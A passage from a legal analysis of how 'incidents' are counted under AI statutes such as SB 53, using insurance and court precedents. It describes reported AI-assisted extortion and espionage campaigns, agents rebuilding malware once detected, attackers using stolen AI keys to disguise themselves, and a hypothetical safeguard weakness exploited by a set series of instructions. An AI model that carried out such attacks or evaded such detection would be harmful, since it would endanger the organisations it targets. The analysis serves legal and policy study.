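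Other specialists link all three retailers. *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a 2026 Cyber Industry Steering Group paper by AXIS, Gallagher, Moody's and Munich Re, describes the attacks on them as a series in which one success encouraged the next. It also discusses the 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, a data-storage provider. Those thefts succeeded because of how the victims had set up the service. The paper considers wider links, such as attackers' politics or a preference for hospitals, but acknowledges that some of the resulting attacks may be hard to distinguish from a rise in ordinary crime.

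### Who decides

Houston Casualty's exclusion lists the evidence for determining whether an event is widespread, including government information, news reports, forensic experts and the insurer's own claims. It does not specify who decides, so in practice the insurer will decide first and a policyholder who disagrees will have to sue. The insurer may not know whether an event is widespread when the first claims arrive, since the 150th other victim could appear weeks later. Chubb partly deals with this delay by not counting the cost of responding to an incident against the limit for widespread events until it is clear that the incident is widespread.

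An outside body has less reason to favor a particular count. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the CMC's technical committee considers events that could cost over £100 million and affect several organizations, if there is enough data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* recommends the committee as the kind of expert panel that could decide whether an event meets a contract's criteria. The committee aims to report within 30 days, while PERILS can take up to six months after an event ends to publish its first loss estimate and may revise it for three years. A developer facing California's 15-day deadline would often have to choose a count before either body published anything.

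### What changed with AI-assisted attacks

In 2025 and 2026, insurers argued mainly about whether their policies cover losses involving AI, and much less about how to count them. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that Romanosky and Robinson, of the research organization RAND, read insurers' regulatory filings and found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most of the market has not declared a position. According to Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, the analytics firm CyberCube drew up a grid of six families of AI events and eleven types of policy, and left every square blank for each insurer to mark as covered, excluded or unclear.

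Some cyber insurers have been clearer. *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (Beinsure, 2026) reported in September that Beazley's cyber cover applies when AI contributes to an attack. In an October interview, *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026), the head of HSB's cyber practice argued that AI-powered attacks should stay within cyber insurance. If an insurer treats an AI-assisted attack like any other, its ordinary event definition should also apply, so a theft carried out with a model would count as the same number of events as the same theft done by hand.

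Insurers' definitions fit AI agents less well when the agents cause harm without an intruder. Rooprai and Saini (2026) note in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers had spent years defining a hack before agents raised new questions. If a company's own agent deletes its customers' data, Houston Casualty's exclusion probably does not apply, because it covers only hacking attacks.

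That exclusion dates from March 2026 but does not mention AI. It would apply to many AI-assisted attacks anyway, because any one of its four links is enough to trigger it. Suppose the model that robs 400 firms finds a different flaw at each one, in software from different vendors. The thefts would share no vulnerability or vendor. If the methods also varied, the insurer would have to show that one person had sent the model, which usually takes investigators the longest to establish.

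## How far insurance precedents carry over to AI statutes

Insurers have listed many links that can make separate losses count as one, but a court applying an AI law might accept none of them. The case for borrowing from insurance rests on three claims, each partly right: the same question arises in both fields, courts have answered it many times, and legislators who use words with a known legal meaning adopt that meaning.

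### Same question, many answers, known words

Insurance policies and the AI laws both require someone to decide when many harms count as one. If 400 thefts share an attacker and a method but include a three-month gap, a judge has to weigh all three facts to decide whether the thefts are a single incident. Judges in insurance cases have weighed each of these factors.

However, judges in insurance cases count incidents to divide a loss between two parties who agreed on a price, while under SB 53 the count can decide whether a developer has to report anything to the state. Harms linked closely enough to count as one incident for the first purpose may not be linked closely enough for the second. Precedents don't always carry over even within insurance, and a statute is less like a liability policy than property insurance is. In the World Trade Center litigation, Walker refused to apply New York's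 liability cases directly to property insurance because the two kinds of cover protect against different things.

The many insurance decisions are useful because lawyers have already tried most of the arguments, but courts have reached conflicting answers. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Parkland Mass Shooting Constitutes A Single "Occurrence"* (2025) notes that courts have counted shootings differently even when they applied the same test to similar policy wording.

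Many of the answers also depend on a rule that resolves doubt in the policyholder's favor. Carlton Fields' *Cause and Effect* reports that the trial judge in the Parkland insurance case thought the number of incidents under Florida law could change depending on which number gave the policyholder more cover. The appeals court reached the same result and, according to Simpson Thacher, refused to consider evidence of what the parties had said while negotiating. A developer that cites *Koikos*, the Florida restaurant case, to show that each victim is a separate incident may therefore be relying on a rule for resolving doubt that does not apply in a dispute with the state.

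A recent federal appeals court decision supports the claim about known words. In April 2023 an industrial site in Richmond, Indiana, caught fire and burned for more than a week, and 150 plaintiffs sued its owners. The case depended on whether their claims arose from "an event or occurrence", a phrase that Congress had left undefined. In *Craig v. City of Richmond, Indiana* (2026), the Seventh Circuit wrote that when Congress borrows words with a well-established legal meaning, it presumably adopts the ideas attached to them. The court then used a legal dictionary's definition of "occurrence" from tort and insurance law: "an accident, event, or continuing condition" that causes injury or damage.

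Insurance precedents help less with the AI laws than with the statute the Seventh Circuit interpreted. California's drafters wrote "incident", while the insurers' usual term is "occurrence". Courts have also not settled what the insurers' term means, since some count by cause, some by effect and some by unfortunate event. The Seventh Circuit turned to tort and insurance because its statute dealt with lawsuits over injuries, whereas SB 53 deals mostly with disclosure. The borrowed definition also made little difference to the outcome, since a single fire is an event under almost any test. The court said it did not need to decide how broad the phrase was.

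### One shooting under a policy and under a statute

Florida's highest court declined to apply insurance precedents when it interpreted a phrase very close to SB 53's. In September 2010, Patrick Dell shot dead his estranged wife and four of her children at her home and wounded a fifth child. Two fathers sued the state's child welfare agency, which had closed its investigation of the family seven months before the shootings. Florida law limited what the state would pay to $100,000 for any one person's claim and $200,000 for all claims "arising out of the same incident or occurrence". Each of the five children's claims could bring at least $100,000 if the shootings were five incidents, but only $40,000 if they were one and the money was split equally.

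The Florida Supreme Court, in *Barnett v. Department of Financial Services* (2020), first asked whether the incident was the agency's failure or Dell's attack. It chose the attack, for three reasons:

- The statute used "act or omission" elsewhere for an agency's mistakes, so "incident or occurrence" probably meant something different.
- Dictionaries define an incident as something that happens, which describes a shooting better than a failure to investigate.
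- A claim does not arise until someone is hurt.

The court then had to decide whether the attack was one incident or several. The fathers pointed out that Dell had shot the children at different moments and in different parts of the house. The judges replied that he had also shot them in one house with one weapon in one criminal episode, and that people commonly describe such a shooting as a single event with many victims.

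The fathers relied on *Koikos*, but the court found insurance cases "unhelpful and unpersuasive". *Koikos* concerned the meaning of "accident" in an insurance policy, and the statute did not use that word. Judges also read an unclear waiver of the state's immunity in favor of the government, whereas they read an unclear policy against the insurer.

The Florida Supreme Court later applied *Barnett* to the Parkland shooting in *Guttenberg v. School Board of Broward County*. The shooting was therefore one incident under the statute, as well as one occurrence under the sheriff's policy. The two rulings match only because a low count benefited the sheriff. If his policy had had no deductible and a small limit per occurrence, the insurance rule would have favored a high count, but the shooting would still have been one incident under the statute.

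*Barnett* is probably the best precedent for the AI laws. A state could cite it to show that an incident includes a whole attack, even one with several victims and acts. A developer could point out that the court treated the attack, not the earlier mistake, as the incident, which suggests that releasing a model is not an incident either. The court also mentioned an older Florida case involving two arrests more than a month apart, and thought anyone would reasonably view those arrests as separate incidents. The 400 thefts over three months are more like the arrests than the shooting, although one attacker's list links them.

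If the text and history of SB 53 leave real doubt, a California court would need its own way to resolve it. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in faucets, the state's Supreme Court said that courts generally give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public. The findings in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and reporting can hardly be standardized if each developer counts incidents in its own way. This supports having a common counting rule but doesn't settle which one. The preference for a broad reading helps the state more, though it cannot easily restore words that the legislature removed.

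### Counting before anything has happened

A judge in an insurance case usually knows when and where each loss happened and who suffered it. A developer assessing a model before release has no actual dates, victims or attacker to consider, because the legal test is "foreseeable and material risk".

Suppose a developer expects criminals to have its model carry out 2,000 thefts without supervision in the coming year, at an average of $1 million each, for an expected total of $2 billion. If no criminal could manage more than five thefts, the most any one attacker could take is about $5 million. But if one criminal could direct the model to rob 1,200 firms at once, that attacker could take $1.2 billion. The size of the largest group of thefts by a common attacker therefore depends on how much damage one user could do rather than on the number of users, and a developer can test for that damage.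 Court decisions about past losses are of little help here. The definitions that insurers write for future cyber catastrophes are more useful, because insurers also have to estimate losses in advance.

Insurance precedents fit the reporting duty better, because a developer reports harm that has already happened. It still needs less guidance from them than an insurer does. An insurer must know whether there were two occurrences, 40 or 400, because the number can change what it pays. A developer deciding whether to report only needs to know whether any one incident passed the threshold. At $3 million per theft, an incident would have to include at least 334 of the 400 thefts to pass it. If at most 200 thefts can be grouped together, no incident passes, and the developer doesn't need to work out how many there were.

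### "Single incident" in the law on mass killings

A law Congress passed, signed in January 2013, lets the US attorney general help with state and local investigations of "mass killings", which it defines as three or more killings "in a single incident". Like the AI laws, it sets a minimum number of victims but doesn't define "incident". Disputes over the count are unlikely to reach a court, because a state or local official has to ask for the help and so has no reason to challenge it.

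An older law is a better guide to what "single incident" might mean. Since 1998, the FBI has been able to investigate "serial killings" when a local police chief asks. The law defines these as three or more killings whose common characteristics suggest that the same person or people committed them. In October 2002, two men shot and killed ten people around Washington, D.C., over about three weeks. Those murders fit the definition of serial killings, but few people would call them a single incident.

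The two laws suggest that when Congress wanted to group separate killings by who committed them, it said so and did not rely on the word "incident". This modestly supports the case of a developer facing the 400 thefts, which are also a series of separate acts by one attacker. The support is limited because Congress passed the laws 15 years apart and some killings could meet both definitions.

### Seventy-five deaths in a single accident

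Lawsuits over a plane crash or a large fire may begin in many courts at once. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Multiparty, multiforum jurisdiction* lets federal courts hear some of them together if they arise from "a single accident" in which at least 75 people died "at a discrete location". This is the closest of the three federal comparisons to the AI laws in structure, because it also uses the word "single" and sets a high casualty threshold.

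Congress was much more specific here than the AI laws' drafters. Under the definition in the *2012 US Code*, an accident has to be sudden, or a natural event that leads to an accident, and the deaths have to occur in one place. A chemical attack that killed 80 people in a railway station could meet both conditions if a court accepted that a deliberate attack can be an "accident". A pathogen released at an airport that killed 80 people in 30 countries would not, because the deaths would be too scattered. SB 53 doesn't limit where the deaths occur, so the 80 deaths from the pathogen could still come from a single incident.

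The extra detail did not prevent disputes, because Congress left "discrete location" undefined. After an August 2023 fire killed about 100 people in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the power company Hawaiian Electric wanted a federal court to hear the lawsuits together. The plaintiffs denied that there had been a single accident at a discrete location, Civil Beat reported. The judge had only a few earlier decisions to work with, including one that treated a burned nightclub in Rhode Island as a discrete location, according to Civil Beat's *Maui Wildfire Cases Will Stay In Maui State Court* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2024) sent around 90 suits back to the state courts.

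LexPlug's *Case v. ANPAC Louisiana Insurance* summarizes a ruling that the failures behind the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina were not a single accident, and that the whole metropolitan area was not a discrete location. The court thought that any other answer would bring every Katrina dispute into federal court. Like many insurance judges, it considered the consequences of a broad definition of a single accident before choosing a narrow one.

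### Red mud in St. Croix and solvents in Washington

The phrase in the Richmond fire case comes from the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005. Courts applying that Act have discussed most carefully how long one event can last. The Act lets defendants move a case from state to federal court if it is a "mass action", in which at least 100 people seek money in a joint trial. It makes an exception if all the claims arise from "an event or occurrence" in the state where the plaintiffs sued and the injuries happened there or in neighboring states.

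An alumina refinery on St. Croix left piles of red mud up to 120 feet high, covering as much as 190 acres. The mud contained arsenic and other hazardous materials, and the wind blew it over nearby homes. In 2012, more than 500 people sued the company that had bought the site ten years earlier. The company wanted the case in federal court, so it argued that "an event" meant a single incident and that the plaintiffs were complaining of many incidents over many years.

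The Third Circuit, in *Abraham v. St. Croix Renaissance Group, L.L.L.P* (2013), agreed that the exception requires a single event but held that a single event can last for years. It approved the trial judge's example of the Civil War, which people call an event although it lasted four years and involved many battles. The court held that circumstances that "share some commonality and persist over a period of time" could be one event, so the case went back to the local court. In January 2014, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *St. Croix Renaissance Group, L.L.L.P. v. Abraham*.

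The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took the opposite view in *Allen v. Boeing* (2015). More than 100 people said that chemicals from a Boeing plant in Washington State had contaminated their groundwater from the 1960s to the 1990s, and that Boeing's contractor, Landau, had been negligent in investigating and cleaning it up. The judges voted two to one to limit the exception to "a single happening". According to Cruz-Alvarez and Canfield (2015), the reasons were that the court had already read the exception narrowly, that the legislative history pointed to one-time accidents such as chemical spills, and that there was a strong preference for hearing interstate cases in federal court. The majority also thought that the Third Circuit's definition made other parts of the Act redundant (quoted in Law360, 2015).

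The earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Nevada v. Bank of America* (2012), is closer to the 400 thefts. Nevada accused the bank of misleading thousands of borrowers, and the court said that fraud in thousands of separate dealings was not a single event. Rawlinson dissented from the ruling in *Jocelyn Allen v. the Boeing Company* partly because she thought the Nevada case was different. Each loan depended on the borrower's circumstances, while Boeing's neighbors all complained of the same pollution. She would have followed the Third Circuit, although she was not sure about calling the Civil War a single event.

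Two other appeals courts adopted a rule between these. The Fifth Circuit held in 2014 that several acts of negligence were one event because they all led to the failure of one gas well. The Eleventh Circuit, in *Spencer v. Specialty Foundry Products Inc* (2020), applied the same idea to claims by 230 foundry workers that ten suppliers had exposed them to toxic chemicals. It held that connected incidents can be one event if they lead to a single event that does the harm, but that separate incidents are not one event just because they involve the same party. The exception did not apply because the workers had used different products at different times, and their lawyer admitted at the hearing that no single event had hurt them all.

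| Court | What counts as one event | The 400 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | Continuing circumstances with something in common | Possibly one |
| Fifth and Eleventh Circuits | Connected incidents that lead to one harmful event | Probably many |
| Ninth Circuit | A single happening | Many |

Even the Third Circuit's test might not treat the thefts as a single incident. The judges rejected the company's argument partly because they could not identify separate incidents within the constant drift of dust, whereas each theft has its own victim, date and amount.

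The word "incident" also helps the developer, because in some insurance cases it means something smaller than an event. The Eleventh Circuit wrote of a series of incidents that make up an event, and the St. Croix company also used "incident" for the smaller unit. In the General Electric case, Graffeo likewise used it for each worker's exposure. This is not a firm rule, since the Seventh Circuit described an event as "some incident or happening", but a state arguing that an incident can be as large as an event would have to address these examples.

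### The same count can help or hurt the public

Boeing and Hawaiian Electric both wanted to be in federal court, but Boeing had to argue against a single event and Hawaiian Electric had to argue for a single accident. The reason is that one statute uses the event to keep cases out of federal court and the other uses the accident to let them in. A broad count has a different effect in each law:

| Law | Effect of counting many harms as one |
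|---|---|
| SB 53's reporting duty | Developers must report more events |
| A shield against lawsuits over catastrophic harm | More victims lose their claims |
| A power to block models that pose a catastrophic risk | Officials can block more models |
| Florida's cap on damages | Victims share one payment |
| The exception in the Class Action Fairness Act | More suits stay in state court |
| The single-accident law | More suits can move to federal court |

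Both of the other kinds of AI law in the table exist as proposals. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield developers from some lawsuits, and a draft from Anthropic includes a power to block models.

Suppose 20 people each use the same model to carry out a poisoning, killing 60 people in total, and that all three AI laws use SB 53's wording. If the poisonings are one incident, the developer has to report them and officials may be able to block the model, but the shield could stop the families from suing. If they are 20 incidents, the families can sue, but the developer may not have to report them and officials may lack the power to block the model. Someone who wants to protect the public would count the poisonings as one incident for reporting and as 20 for the shield. The better count for the blocking power is less clear, because a mistake could keep a useful model from everyone.

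Courts already have rules that could produce this difference. *Barnett* repeats a traditional one, that judges should narrowly interpret laws that change the common law. A shield takes away the ordinary right to sue, so a court might count its incidents strictly, even if it read the same words generously in a reporting law. But this difference would be hard to maintain if legislators copied the phrase from one law into the other, because courts usually assume that copied words keep their meaning, especially after a court has interpreted them. If a state won a broad count in a reporting case, developers might later cite it to escape lawsuits. Newman gave a similar warning in his dissent in the defective panels case.

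### What a court can safely borrow

The insurance cases are most useful for their list of possible links between harms. A judge can consider each link without accepting any insurer's or policyholder's count of incidents.

| Link | Example | Use under the AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two vault break-ins 40 minutes apart | Useful once the harm has happened |
| Place | Airliners blown up on one airstrip | Useful for weapons, much less for cyberattacks |
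| One attacker or plan | Organized fuel thefts at EOTT | Relevant, but California removed "scheme" |
| Method or flaw | Houston Casualty's widespread events | Relevant, but can join attackers who never met |
| Unbroken chain of causes | A car that hits one vehicle and then another | Strong for a worm that spreads by itself |
| One early decision | Owens-Illinois's decision to sell asbestos | Weak, because the incident must involve a model's behavior |

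Of the links that can join harms into a single incident, a shared early decision carries over worst. Hogan could treat the sale of insulation as the occurrence because the policies covered the company's liability for selling it. Under SB 53, the incident has to involve one of the listed model behaviors, and a company's decision to release the model is not on the list. *Barnett* and the Seventh Circuit's ruling on the Richmond fire also place the event at the injury, not at the earlier carelessness.

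The long dispute over "occurrence" is also useful, mainly as a warning about undefined terms. Congress defined "accident" but not "discrete location", and the Maui lawsuits depended on what the undefined term meant. The AI laws leave even more undefined.

A court should not borrow a default rule for counting incidents from the insurance cases. Florida's preference for coverage, the New York court's count of separate exposures and the Delaware court's count of a single occurrence for DuPont were all ways of deciding who should pay under a contract. If the evidence leaves the links between harms uncertain, a court applying the AI laws can rely on the ordinary burden of proof. A state attorney general who sues over a missed report must prove that the developer had a duty to report, and therefore that the harms belonged to one incident.

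## Coordinated attacks and campaigns of many small attacks

When one group uses an AI model to attack hundreds of firms, a state has to show what makes those attacks a single incident. Its chances depend partly on how the group worked:

- In a **simultaneous attack**, a group strikes many targets at about the same time under one plan.
- In a **campaign**, a group attacks different targets under one plan over weeks or months.
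- In a **self-directed run**, someone gives an AI system a goal and leaves it to move from target to target on its own.

These overlap, since a campaign can consist of several self-directed runs.

### Four hundred ransoms

Suppose the 400 firms from the earlier example lose their money to extortion. One group draws up the list of targets and uses one frontier model to break into each firm, copy its data and threaten to publish it. Every firm pays $3 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. The group starts the model three times, for one-day bursts with two weeks between them. The model hits 150 firms in the first burst, 150 in the second and 100 in the third. It uses the same hacking tools throughout but finds a different flaw at each firm, and nobody supervises it once a burst has started.

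| Counted by | Incidents | Largest incident | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 400 | $3 million | No |
| Burst | 3 | $450 million | No |
| Plan | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |

Even the two largest bursts together caused only $900 million in damage, so the state has to link all three to reach the threshold. A judge who compromises on three incidents would therefore help the developer as much as one who counts 400.

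A court could reach any of these counts. The count is 400 under the effect test and under Florida's focus on the last act before the injury, because each firm suffered its own break-in. It is probably also 400 under New York's test, since no break-in caused the next, although a judge who cared most about timing might find three. *EOTT*, the California diesel case, supports a count of one if the state can prove the scheme. The developer still has the better argument on these facts, because "single incident" is closer in meaning to "one event".

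The state would have a much stronger case if the group had hit all 400 firms on one night. Kerr's observer would see attacks made at one time, by one method and for one purpose, and the distance between victims matters little when the attacks arrive over a network. Even then the state could lose, because the arbitrators in the *Aioi* dispute counted the attacks on the two towers as two events.

### Changing one fact at a time

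The next table gives the largest incident, in millions of dollars, under five ways of linking the attacks. Each column after the first two changes only one fact. Only amounts above 1,000 exceed the threshold.

| What links the attacks | Original facts | Same flaw at every firm | One day between bursts | New tools for each burst | Copycat carries out the third burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each break-in counts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
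| Closeness in time | 450 | 450 | Up to 1,200 | 450 | 450 |
| One scheme | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Same tools | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 450 | 1,200 |
| Same flaw | 3 | 1,200 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A shared flaw changes the answer only under a rule that counts by flaw, because the model still has to break into each firm separately. If one payroll company held all 400 firms' data and the model broke in there once, the attack would be a single incident under most tests, even if the ransom demands went out over a month. A developer could still argue that each demand caused its own loss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that used AI agents for nearly all of the work in an attack of this kind. The group broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

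The length of the pause matters when a court asks how close together the attacks were. With one day between bursts, the operation takes five days, which fits inside a seven-day hours clause and might look like one event to an ordinary person. With 45 days between them, the third burst falls on day 93, so a 90-day window would exclude it and leave a total of $900 million. A pause does not end a scheme, but a court would want to know why the group stopped. The plan continued if the group was waiting for ransoms, but there may have been two plans if it had split up and later re-formed.

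New tools make the bursts of attacks look less alike but don't change the scheme. They are also weaker evidence of a new decision than they used to be, because AI agents can change the tools many times without anyone making a new plan. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, in which AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had.

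If a copycat carried out some of the attacks, the original group's total falls to $900 million, which is below the threshold under a rule that adds up harm by scheme. A rule that adds up harm by tool still reaches the threshold, but only by combining the attacks of two gangs that may never have met. Investigators can find it hard to tell a copycat from an affiliate. Anthropic studied several sets of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, who seemed to work separately with their own tools. It judged from their methods and objectives that they belonged to one operation. A court that required proof of a common scheme might want more evidence than similar methods and objectives.

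### What real campaigns have looked like

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's model, Claude, to steal data from organizations including hospitals and emergency services, then demanded money to keep it private. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), also from Anthropic, describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's 2026 account describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found a way to attack an AI company that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 such companies.

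Two more cases became public in autumn 2026. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) describes breaches discovered by the security firm Gambit, which also found that the agents had planted code on shopping sites to copy customers' card details. In October, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) revealed that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, running the agents with an open-source tool called Cairn.

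| Campaign | Targets | Period | What people did | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude | At least 17 organizations | About a month in 2025 | Directed the operation | No total; ransom demands mostly from $75,000 to $500,000 |
| Espionage with Claude | About 30, with a handful of confirmed break-ins | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Chose targets and approved the main steps | No dollar figure |
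| Attacks on AI companies | About 30 | About four days in 2026 | Set the scope for each target | No dollar figure |
| Card theft | 27 organizations breached | Reported in September 2026 | One operator automated more than 100 attacks | More than 600,000 card records |
| Cairn attacks on online stores | More than 1,200 sites tried, over 100 companies breached | From September 25, 2026 | Wrote the agents' instructions | None established |

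The extortion campaign could be counted as 17 incidents, one per victim, or as a single scheme, but it falls far below the threshold either way. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of $1 billion. Passing the threshold would have taken more than 2,000 victims paying that amount. In Anthropic's simulated summary of the criminal's requests, Claude is told to move on to the next victim after finishing with one, which supports treating the campaign as one continuing act. However, the criminal picked targets opportunistically from the results of internet scans rather than deciding on all 17 at the start, which supports counting the attacks separately.

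The espionage operation looks more like a simultaneous attack, because Claude worked on several targets in parallel. But people gave Claude the targets and had to approve each move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Because each approval was a separate human act, Illinois courts might well count each break-in separately. The attacks on the 30 AI companies are a better candidate for a single incident, because one criminal used one method over four days. Even so, a 72-hour window would have excluded about a quarter of those attacks if they came at a steady pace.

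Even with all 27 breaches counted together, the card thefts would pass the threshold only if the average loss per stolen record were nearly $1,700. The number of records alone does not establish a dollar loss. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) attributes the attacks to one operator, which would help prove a scheme.

The Cairn campaign is the closest match to the 400-firm example. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), a researcher at the security firm NorForge estimated that each successful break-in cost about $50 in model use. At that price, breaking into 400 firms would cost about $20,000, but getting $3 million out of each would be harder. Reuters could not determine whether the operator had taken any data, and NorForge believed the aim was to keep access to shops' payment systems and profit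 from it later. If the operator did later steal through that access, a court would first have to decide whether the incident was the break-in or the theft. Kerr had to make the same choice between the hijackings and the explosions at Dawson's Field.

A single self-directed run is also hard to define. NorForge found more than 1,100 "projects" on 14 Cairn control panels. Successful projects took just under 23 hours on average, so 100 of them would have taken about 96 days if run one at a time. The campaign was less than four weeks old when Reuters reported it, so many projects must have run at once. A court could count more than 1,100 runs by project, 14 by control panel or one by operator. In the espionage case, Claude split its work among sub-agents and kept its notes from one session to the next. If a court counted each software process as a run, the total would depend on how the attacker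 had set up the software.

### Campaigns that people supervise

The number of incidents may not matter if people closely supervised the campaign, because California's category for cyberattacks, extortion and theft applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition that AGORA reproduces doesn't require the supervisor to have good intentions, so a criminal who checks a model's every step is still supervising it.

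The 2025 extortion campaign probably falls outside the category for this reason. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand, but Anthropic later wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". If so, even a similar campaign that took $1 billion would not qualify, unless the model had also evaded the control of its user or developer.

The espionage case is harder. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. A developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight because the person could have stopped the attack, and a state could reply that a few minutes spent approving hours of work is a formality. The law sets no minimum level of oversight, and Anthropic's report refers to both "human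 supervision" and "minimal human oversight".

The problem remains in later campaigns. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described in 2026, but that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Evidence that one person directed every attack is the best proof of a common scheme, but it can also hurt the state's case because it tends to prove that someone supervised the model. The state would have its strongest case against the developer of a model that received one instruction and then worked alone. The instruction would connect the attacks, and no later human decision would separate them. The Cairn campaign comes fairly close to this, since the operator gave the agents written instructions and they worked for about a day on each successful project. The AI laws would still apply only if the agents ran on a frontier model.

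### The cost of counting narrowly or broadly

Under a narrow count, the attacker's choice of targets can decide whether the law applies. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, according to Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). That loss exceeds the threshold under almost any way of counting, so a dispute under the AI laws would be about the model's role and how closely people supervised it. If hackers instead stole the same total by taking $3 million from each of 2,000 companies, a court that counted by victim would find no incident larger than $3 million. Yet a model that can defeat 2,000 different companies' defenses is at least as worrying as one that can defeat a single exchange's.

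The model itself could keep each incident small. In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude analyzed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. If a model bases each ransom on what the firm can afford, each demand will usually be far less than $1 billion, however many firms it attacks.

A broad count has the opposite fault, because ordinary crimes can add up to a catastrophe. Criminal groups seldom stop after one victim, and a scheme to extort money from firms can continue indefinitely. A gang that used a model to take $20 million every month would pass the threshold in its 51st month, even if nothing unusual happened that month. The casualty threshold is even easier to reach this way. If a gang disabled 26 hospitals over several years and two patients at each were seriously injured, the total would be 52. Attacks on essential services are already happening. The Hacker News' *Switzerland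 Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that two of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded against such services.

As attacks become more common, a broad rule for adding up harms will produce totals above the threshold more often. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches in October 2026. Many put the rise between 30% and 100%, compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. If every long-running gang's attacks eventually counted as a catastrophe, officials would receive many reports about persistent crime and might pay less attention to a sudden emergency.

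Developers would also struggle to apply a broad count within a reporting deadline. Anthropic's investigators already group malicious activity by the people behind it, but the company's account of the extortion campaign gives only a minimum number of possible victims and no figure for total losses. Stolen accounts make this grouping harder. Anthropic found that some attackers used AI access keys stolen from earlier victims to run later attacks, so the activity appeared to come from those victims.

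The case for adding the harms together is stronger in the 400-firm example than for a gang with no fixed targets, because the group chose every victim before the first break-in. If the group later added firms that the model happened to find, the state would have to prove that the original plan covered them. The total would reach the threshold only if at least 334 firms were part of the plan.

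## Repeated misuse of one released model

In the 400-firm example, the state can at least point to one group behind every attack. Suppose instead that 30 criminal groups that have never been in contact misuse the same model, which a company released in January. Because of a weakness in the model's safeguards, a certain series of instructions makes it attack any business the user names and carry on without supervision. Over the next ten months, each group exploits the weakness once and does $40 million of damage, for a total of $1.2 billion. Twenty of the groups learned the method from a post on an online forum, and the other ten discovered it themselves.

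To get above $1 billion, a state has to join at least 26 of the 30 attacks. It could try to treat any of four things as the single incident:

| Possible incident | Attacks joined | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | 30 | $1.2 billion |
| Weakness in the safeguards | 30 | $1.2 billion |
| Forum post | 20 | $800 million |
| Each misuse | 1 | $40 million |

The phrase "single incident" most easily fits each misuse taken separately, since each has a date, a victim and a model carrying out a cyberattack. Under most of the American tests, there would be 30 incidents.

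The forum post isn't enough to make the attacks a single incident, because ten of the 30 groups didn't need it. Even if all 30 had read it, the post would connect their attacks less closely than the release of a computer worm connects the infections that follow, because each group still had to choose a victim and decide to attack.

### The argument for the release

The case for treating the release as the incident resembles the argument that an asbestos maker's decision to sell was one occurrence. It needs four premises:

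1. A decision can be an incident.
2. The company made only one decision to release the model.
3. All 30 losses arose from that decision.
4. The release is the kind of incident that SB 53 describes.

The English Court of Appeal accepted that the decision not to put a temporary roof over Sky's building was an event, which is some authority for calling a decision an incident. But people don't normally call a planned product launch an incident, and in *Barnett* the Florida Supreme Court treated the shooting as the incident, rather than the agency's earlier mistake.

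It may also be unclear whether there was only one release. Companies often release a model in stages. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a California hearing on August 10, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was finding software flaws in April and that the company released it to the public in June as Fable 5, with safeguards. Companies also update models after release. Suppose the company in the example replaced its model twice without fixing the weakness, and ten groups misused each version. If each version counts as a separate release, the largest total for any one release is $400 million, and a company could keep its incidents small by updating often.

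The losses arose from the release in the sense that nobody could have misused the model without it. British pubs' losses likewise would not have happened without the first COVID-19 infections, but Butcher still found the two too remote from each other. Here, 30 criminals' decisions come between the release and the damage. The state's best response is that the company could foresee those decisions, because criminals routinely test safeguards and safeguards are meant to stop them.

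The last premise is the weakest because SB 53's definition separates the developer's conduct from the incident. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model must materially contribute to the harm, and the incident must be one "involving a frontier model doing" a listed act. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so releasing a model falls under the developer's conduct. This suggests that the incident is what the model does after release.

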